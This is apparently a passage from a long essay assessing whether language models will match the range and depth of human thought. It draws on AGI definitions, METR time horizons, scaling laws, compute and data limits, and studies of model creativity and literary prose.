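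The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that looked up its replies in a table listing a good reply to every possible typed conversation would behave perfectly, he argued, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that behaviour isn't enough and that what we know about how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence. Vannacci made a related argument in *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, 2026). He wrote that we have an alternative explanation for clever behaviour in language models but not in humans, because we know that developers optimised the models to predict tokens.

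Vannacci wants evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain. No computer program could provide it, because every program's behaviour follows from its mechanism. Knowing that a network learned to predict tokens also doesn't tell us how it solves a particular equation. Maudlin's objection is better, but a forecaster who asks only about the quality of the work can ignore it unless a model has merely stored the answers to well-known problems.

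### A stricter test

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion using a standard that sounds almost as modest. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult".

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The psychologists looked for groups of tasks on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as a broad ability. The list has ten abilities and leaves out physical ones such as touch and movement. Each ability is worth ten points, and Hendrycks and colleagues define a total score of 100% as AGI.

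The ten points are split among narrower skills. In reading and writing, for example, recognising letters is worth one point, and comprehension, writing and correct usage are worth three each. GPT-4 scored 0 for recognising letters, 2 for comprehension, 3 for writing and 1 for usage, or six in total. People grade the models by hand and can use the best tests available at the time, which makes the measure harder to game than a fixed benchmark but leaves more to the grader's judgement.

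| Ability (10 points each) | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Naming the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Writing a paragraph on the benefits of exercise | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around flights and fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
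| Working memory | Putting a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarising a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Telling whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
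| Speed | Drawing circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers work around it by giving models very long context windows. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which make a system look more general than it is. They argue that long context windows fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

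This is the main disagreement between the two papers. Chen and colleagues judge a model by what it can do, however it does it, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it has the underlying ability. A person who could form no new memories would score at most 90%, and most of us would still say that she had general intelligence. David Duffy made much the same point on Daily Nous, comparing language models to patients with memory disorders. Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument about the word "intelligence". But such a patient would struggle to do original work that takes years, so the zero may matter more for depth than for the definition of AGI.

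The total is a strange way to summarise these results. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but they add the ten scores, which lets high scores make up for low ones. If they had multiplied the scores, GPT-5 would have got zero. They admit that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the ten scores separately.

Even a score of 100% would be very weak evidence that a model could match the best human work. GPT-4 already had full marks for writing in 2023, because writing here means clear, organised prose. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring the combined skills of all well-educated people. A good paragraph about exercise might be weak evidence of a person's wider ability, and it is even weaker evidence of a model's, because models' abilities are so uneven. A model could also write a masterpiece without scoring 100%, since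 the score includes skills that a novelist doesn't need, such as moving a mouse quickly.

The published scores are old. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used a score from their original table. Others may have graded newer models, as the method allows, but the 57% score does not measure the best systems of late 2026.

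### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Huang had said the same thing in March, according to Fortune (2026), but that time the podcaster Lex Fridman had defined AGI for him as an AI that could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang added that the company didn't have to stay that valuable.

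Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, the Spanish AI researcher López de Mántaras called the claims by OpenAI's executives a marketing strategy to attract investors.

Marcus had objected to Chen and colleagues on similar grounds. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. But in his first reaction to Astra, which forum users quote in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called it impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He was pleased that it seemed to build explicit symbolic models of the world, something he had recommended for nearly a decade. He did not know how robust this ability was, and he expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked. As far as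 he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, then turned to a list that includes Nobel-calibre discoveries. The criticism is fair if he meant the bet as a test of AGI. It doesn't show that Astra meets the earlier definition, though. That would require grading Astra on all ten abilities. Marcus's harder tasks are still more useful than that definition for judging range and depth.

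The strongest evidence of Astra's flexibility comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results are hard to explain as recall of stored answers. But the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, says even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

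Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

People also credit Astra with work that it only partly did. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalised and verified the proof. Astra's part is relevant to the formalising task in the bet, but one proof is far from the required 20 out of 20. The split of work between the two models also weakens any claim that Astra alone is AGI. It matters less for range and depth, since language models could together match the best human work even if no single model did all of it.

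In October 2026, Demis Hassabis expected AGI to arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April he had said that continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning were still missing. The first two are close to the ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Hassabis would gain as much as Brockman from announcing that his own company had built AGI, though he has little reason to announce that a competitor has.

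## Whether progress since 2018 can be projected forward

In 2018, nobody could have seriously claimed that a language model had general intelligence, but by 2026 four academics were arguing it in *Nature*. Most forecasts that models will match human thought within a few years assume that progress like this will continue, so they depend on what caused it and how long those causes will last.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-6

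OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. It had 117 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. OpenAI pretrained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained a separate copy for each task. One copy read four-sentence stories and chose the right ending from two options about 87% of the time. Google's BERT followed in October with up to 340 million parameters. It learned by filling in words that engineers had hidden, using the text on both sides, while GPT-1 learned by predicting the next word. BERT was good at sorting texts into categories and finding answers in a paragraph, but it couldn't write an essay.

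GPT-2, released in 2019, differed from its predecessor mainly in size. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any text without further training, but the result did not always make sense. For example, OpenAI's best-known sample is a news story about unicorns in the Andes that describes them as four-horned.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text. When given a few examples of a new task, it would often continue the pattern, though OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it to do so. It got almost all two-digit sums right, 80% of three-digit sums, and about 10% of five-digit sums. Readers could barely tell its short news articles from real ones.

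The next big change was in how models were trained. OpenAI added training on instructions and reinforcement learning from people's ratings. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT used a similar method.

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. GPT-4 comfortably passed a simulated bar exam, but scored only 2 out of 5 on an English literature exam that American teenagers take for college credit.

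In late 2024, o1 changed how long a model reasons before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

The systems of late 2026 combine all these changes and can also operate software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on 17 November 2026 and can build a valuation workbook or draft an investment memo from a set of source files, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI says that on a test using real spreadsheets and reports, the newer model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

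Progress since 2018 has come from several sources, each most important at a different time. Anyone who projects it forward is partly assuming that researchers will find new sources when the present ones run out.

### Scaling laws

The most regular part of this history is the fall in prediction error. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's average error on new text falls smoothly as engineers increase its size, its training data and the computation they use. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in 2022 with the formula

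*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

Here *L* is the average penalty per token (the −log *p* of pretraining), *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of this penalty that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at about 406, *B* at about 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Because the exponents are small, reducing the error takes large increases in parameters and data. Ten times as many parameters shrink the *N* term to 46% of its previous size, and ten times as much data shrinks the *D* term to 52%. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so halving the removable error takes about 100 times as much.

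Scaling laws are good at predicting error. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But scaling laws are much less useful for predicting abilities. One scaling law gives an error of 2.00 for a model of GPT-3's size and 1.94 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had fewer parameters but nearly five times as much training text. That difference means Chinchilla typically gave the correct token a probability about 7% higher. Yet on multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 got 44% and Chinchilla got 68%. Better training text may explain some of the gain, but nobody could have predicted the exam scores from the scaling law.

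A language model's prediction error is an average over all tokens, and very few of them depend on a difficult thought. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard deduction, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 90%. The average error falls by only about 0.0002. Smooth improvement can also look sudden because errors compound. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 1% to 82%.

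Most training text is ordinary writing, so falling prediction error mainly shows that models are getting better at predicting ordinary writing. It is very weak evidence about whether they will be able to write something exceptional.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure abilities more directly. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's predicted chance of success is

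*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizons in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except for GPT-2's, which comes from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from Epoch AI.

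| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162 |

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. After expanding its test set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 109 days for the period since 2024, so the choice of tasks noticeably affects the estimate.

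The latest models are almost too capable for METR's test to measure. METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if the test has enough tasks that the model fails, and the longest task in the January set takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had people complete just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

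In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, but even with these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

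Errors in individual horizons have a limited effect on a forecast. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

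Difficulty for a model also rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models took about 21 months, from GPT-4 to o1, to cover roughly the first of these increases, and only 11 months, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, to cover most of the second. Adjusting for difficulty therefore makes recent progress look faster. But the finding also shows that equal multiples of human time needn't be equally difficult, and almost nobody has tested models on tasks that take people weeks.

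### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index rises linearly, while METR's horizons rise exponentially. Points on the index have no natural meaning, because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. In later data, it finds a steady rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning.

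The two measures agree fairly well. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points have corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double about every 4.3 months. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of four series and checking how well each curve predicted later results. The series were the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code. On the first three, the best fit overall was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models had made a single jump and then improved two to three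 times as fast as the others.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such a restricted setting. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed an acceleration.

Future progress is less certain than the test's headline result suggests. On individual measures, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Epoch also cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

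### From half a day to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it has to grow by a factor of 167, or double about 7.4 times, to reach that length.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | Late 2027 |
| Four months | Wiblin's figure for the period since mid-2024 | Mid-2028 |
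| Seven months | METR's original trend since 2019 | Spring 2030 |

The projected date also depends on the starting point. With a four-month doubling time, it ranges from September 2027 to the end of 2028 across METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The required reliability affects the date more. Todd puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour, and going from one hour to 2,000 would take 11 doublings, or until autumn 2029.

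All these dates assume that the relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is stays the same for tasks far longer than any in METR's January set. Many people expect it to become more favourable, since a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks may be able to do so over several months. But a reader of Todd's blog doubted this, pointing out that a junior programmer who becomes good at projects of several weeks isn't automatically ready to run one of several years.

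### Why a year-long task does not measure depth

A model that could do a year's software work would be extremely useful, but the length of a task doesn't measure how good the result has to be. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem. This requires persistence and organisation, but not necessarily originality. For example, moving a company's payroll system to a new programming language might take a programmer a year and require no new ideas.

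Great work can also be done quickly. Keats wrote "On First Looking into Chapman's Homer" in a few hours one morning in 1816, after a night of reading with a friend. A 12-hour horizon is much longer than the time he spent, but it is no reason to expect a model to write a sonnet as good.

METR scores its software tasks automatically, so a barely adequate program that passes the tests counts as much as a brilliant one. METR has acknowledged that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. METR also rated the tasks in its original paper for messiness on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2, and none scored above 8. According to Second Thoughts, producing a good research paper would score at least 9.

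Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A horizon for fiction would be hard to define, because the hours a novelist spends on a book are a poor guide to its quality.

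METR came closer to testing depth in November, when it added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but they are more relevant to depth than another doubling of the software horizon would be.

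### The argument from past progress

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument from past progress in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and noted that the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. He expected the computation used in training to keep growing about threefold a year, and algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year. Another jump of the same size could then produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He wrote that this forecast only required believing that the trends would continue.

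For the full range and depth of human thought, the argument goes like this:

1. Since 2018, more computation, more data and better methods have reliably made language models more capable.
2. These inputs will keep growing or improving at about the same rate for several more years.
3. This will continue to bring gains as large as before, in every field.
4. The distance from current models to the best human work is no greater than the distance models have already covered.
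5. So models will match the best human work in every field within several years.

The first premise is clearly true. The comparison with schoolchildren makes the fourth look safer than it is, because most children finish school but very few become great mathematicians or novelists, however long they study. GPT-4's abilities also didn't match any single school age, since it could pass a bar exam but did badly in school English. Even if it had been as capable as a high-school student in every subject, nobody would know how many more jumps it would take to write a novel as good as *Middlemarch*.

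### Measures that move

Benchmarks are most useful to researchers while scores on them are changing. When every model gets nearly full marks, researchers move on to a harder test, and they learn little from a test on which every model scores zero. The benchmarks they keep using therefore tend to show steady progress, even if models are not improving at things nobody knows how to test.

A language model can outscore people on a reading benchmark without reading better than they do, as happened in 2018. On SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, BERT scored 93.2 and people scored 91.2. Yet Second Thoughts points out that language models were still no help with nearly all real work. The answer to a SQuAD question was always a phrase in the paragraph, so a model could often find it by matching words. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown that adding one irrelevant sentence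 to each paragraph reduced the average score of 16 models from 75 to 36.

Modern tests are much harder to pass in this way, and progress is also visible in work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so if the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months.

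Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate real ability. He finds an 80% horizon (the length of task that models complete 80% of the time) of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed the same and each doubling took four months, it would delay a forecast by 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted.

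OpenAI's figures are consistent with agents having become much better at long tasks they used to fail, while still making occasional mistakes on short ones. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

So how researchers choose measures can't explain away the progress in software, but it undermines the third premise, which is about every field.

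### Gains that happen only once

A company can keep improving how well a model follows instructions, but it can make the jump from a model that doesn't follow them to one that mostly does only once.

Reinforcement learning may have produced a similar gain. Suppose a company uses 99 units of computation to pretrain a model and 1 for reinforcement learning. It can increase the reinforcement learning 100-fold and only double its total computation. A second 100-fold increase would raise the total about 50-fold. A company in this position could have two or three years of very fast progress that it couldn't afford to repeat.

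This is one reason the philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, a prediction discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. Ord has also argued that many recent gains came from letting models reason for longer. Unlike pretraining, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of each use of the model.

A single model can also make a temporary gain look like a new trend. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months. Todd thought in the spring that its unusually good results might have come from an exceptionally large increase in training computation. If so, Mythos would have brought later progress forward without increasing the long-run rate.

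Epoch's April test doesn't show whether the gain from reasoning models is temporary. The models kept improving quickly after the initial jump, but companies were still rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning at the time, which would produce a faster trend only until they could no longer afford such increases.

The best reason to expect more gains is that researchers have kept finding them. When making models larger became expensive, better training methods made them more useful, and long reasoning followed. Progress can stay fairly steady as long as new gains arrive before earlier ones run out. It showed little sign of slowing by October 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Still, a record of one discovery roughly every two years is a weaker basis for a forecast than a physical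 law, and nobody can say what the next discovery will be useful for.

### Compute, data and money

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would exceed a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost a trillion dollars by about 2035, nearly 1% of the world's present annual output. The growth has to slow before long, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. Chip factories and the power stations that supply data centres also take years to build.

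If growth in computation slowed, progress would continue because algorithms are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If the computation used in training also grows fourfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to using 24 times as much computation each year. If companies stopped increasing their computation, efficiency alone would provide a sixfold gain, which on a logarithmic scale is 56% of the previous pace. A four-month doubling time would then lengthen to about seven months. If computation stopped growing at the start of 2027, the horizon would reach a working year in the autumn of 2029 instead of mid-2028.

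This is probably too optimistic, because a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow the gains in efficiency, although AI assistance in research would speed them up. These limits matter a great deal if the best human work is 20 doublings away, but a forecast of a few years may only require the present pace to last until about 2028.

Data is the limit that matters most for depth. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, training on all 300 trillion, 20 times as much, would reduce the *D* term by a little more than half. After that, developers would have to find another way to improve their models.

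Developers already have reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming. They can also have models write new training text, but the quality of that text is hard to judge in literature. The world has only a few thousand great novels, and developers have probably already used most of those that exist in digital form. If models need more examples than that to learn to write one, a larger data centre will help only if it lets them learn more from each book.

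## Whether models can write with the depth of the best authors

A shortage of great novels would matter less if models could learn to write them by practising, as they do with proofs. But a novel can't be checked the way a proof can. Readers have to judge it, and they are slow, disagree with each other and change their minds. *Moby-Dick* sold badly after Melville published it in 1851, and most critics didn't recognise it as a great novel until the 1920s.

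Judging also takes many readings. If readers pick the better of two drafts of a novel only 55% of the time, a developer would need about 400 comparisons to be fairly sure which draft is better. Each comparison means reading two drafts, so at eight hours a draft, the total is 6,400 hours of reading.

Automatic judges are much cheaper than human ones, but they are weak on the qualities that matter most here. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an automatic judge's scores for 15 long stories correlated with human scores at 0.55 overall, but at only 0.38 for style and creativity. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 machine-written poems in the Tang style and found serious faults in the metre that the model judges had not penalised.

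### How preference training narrows a model's writing

Developers reduce the cost of judging by training a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If a response *y* has original probability *p*(*y*) and reward *r*(*y*), the best solution gives it a new probability proportional to

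*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Suppose a model has three ways to open a story, and β is 0.1.

| Opening | Original probability | Reward | *p* × exp(*r*/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1.0 | 11,013 | 92% |
| Second | 30% | 0.8 | 894 | 7.5% |
| Third | 20% | 0.5 | 30 | 0.2% |

The second opening is nearly as good as the first, but the model now uses it only a quarter as often as before. The third used to begin one story in five and now begins one in 400. With β at 1, the first opening's share would rise only to 58%, but the model would learn much less from people's preferences.

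An average reward doesn't show how much readers disagreed. The third opening could have a reward of 0.5 because everyone found it mediocre, or because half the readers loved it and half hated it, and training would suppress it equally in both cases. This makes average reward a bad way to find ambitious fiction, which often divides its first readers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgements for each example they studied and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well on responses that people disagreed about.

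Real training doesn't reach the formula's optimum exactly, but it seems to move models towards it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared very short stories from successive training stages of two families of open models, and found that later training made the stories more predictable. When the same models judged other models' stories, later training barely increased their preference for predictable writing. So a model may still recognise an unusual story that it has become unlikely to write.

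### Sameness within and between models

Jiang and colleagues studied how far this narrowing goes in more than 70 models, taking 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that two texts with the same meaning have a similarity near 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors seemed to fall into two groups, describing time as either a river or a weaver.

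But two responses to the same prompt will always be fairly similar, since they share a subject and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Neither study had people answer the same prompts, and if 750 people each wrote a metaphor about time, many would probably choose a river too.

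Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. They are right that the responses don't form two groups, but using one image in four-fifths of them doesn't make the models look more imaginative. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and just changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

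Models from different companies still have recognisable habits. In November, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could each name the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The texts included short stories. So the models don't all write identically, but one would also expect a recognisable house style if each model had only a narrow range.

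### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists often measure creativity through divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs:

*S* = (100/21) Σ (1 − cos(*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*)),

where *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are the embeddings of the two words in a pair.

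*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, using 500 lists from each model. Several models, including GPT-4, scored higher than the average person, but none reached the average score of the more creative half of people.

A model can score below the average of the top half of people and still beat most people, because that average is well above the median for the whole group. When set to choose words more randomly, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of human scores.

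GPT-4's lists were also much less varied than a reader might think from seeing only one. The word "microscope" appeared in 70% of them, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%.

The test may not measure creativity in machines. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program pick nouns at random from a dictionary database. With their method of measuring distance, no family of models scored higher than this program. People who score well on the test also tend to do well on other tests of creativity, but a program that picks words at random does not.

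Nakajima and colleagues then required the words to be related to a cue, such as "unity", as well as different from each other. Smaller models generally did best on this version, while more advanced ones chose more appropriate but less novel words. The researchers suspect that the later stages of training cause this, but they didn't test it directly. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models and found that larger ones scored higher on the original task, but that the gains shrank as models grew. It found diminishing returns for film synopses too. So making models larger probably won't be enough, but a different training method could still help.

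Scores like these are weak evidence of literary skill. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared haiku and film synopses, and people's scored higher than those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a program scored them on how widely their meanings ranged, and no reader judged their quality.

### The fine-tuning experiment

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on literary prose. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes tried to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

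The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author. They kept the passage that the writers were imitating out of the training text.

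They report odds ratios, which can make a preference sound stronger than it is. A ratio of 1.87, for example, means that readers chose the machine's passage 58% of the time, not that they chose it nearly twice as often as the other one. The square root of the ratio gives the odds in a single comparison, and the percentages below come from those odds.

| Judges | Question | Machine preferred, prompting only | Machine preferred, after fine-tuning |
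|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better writing | 27% (ratio 0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | Better writing | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

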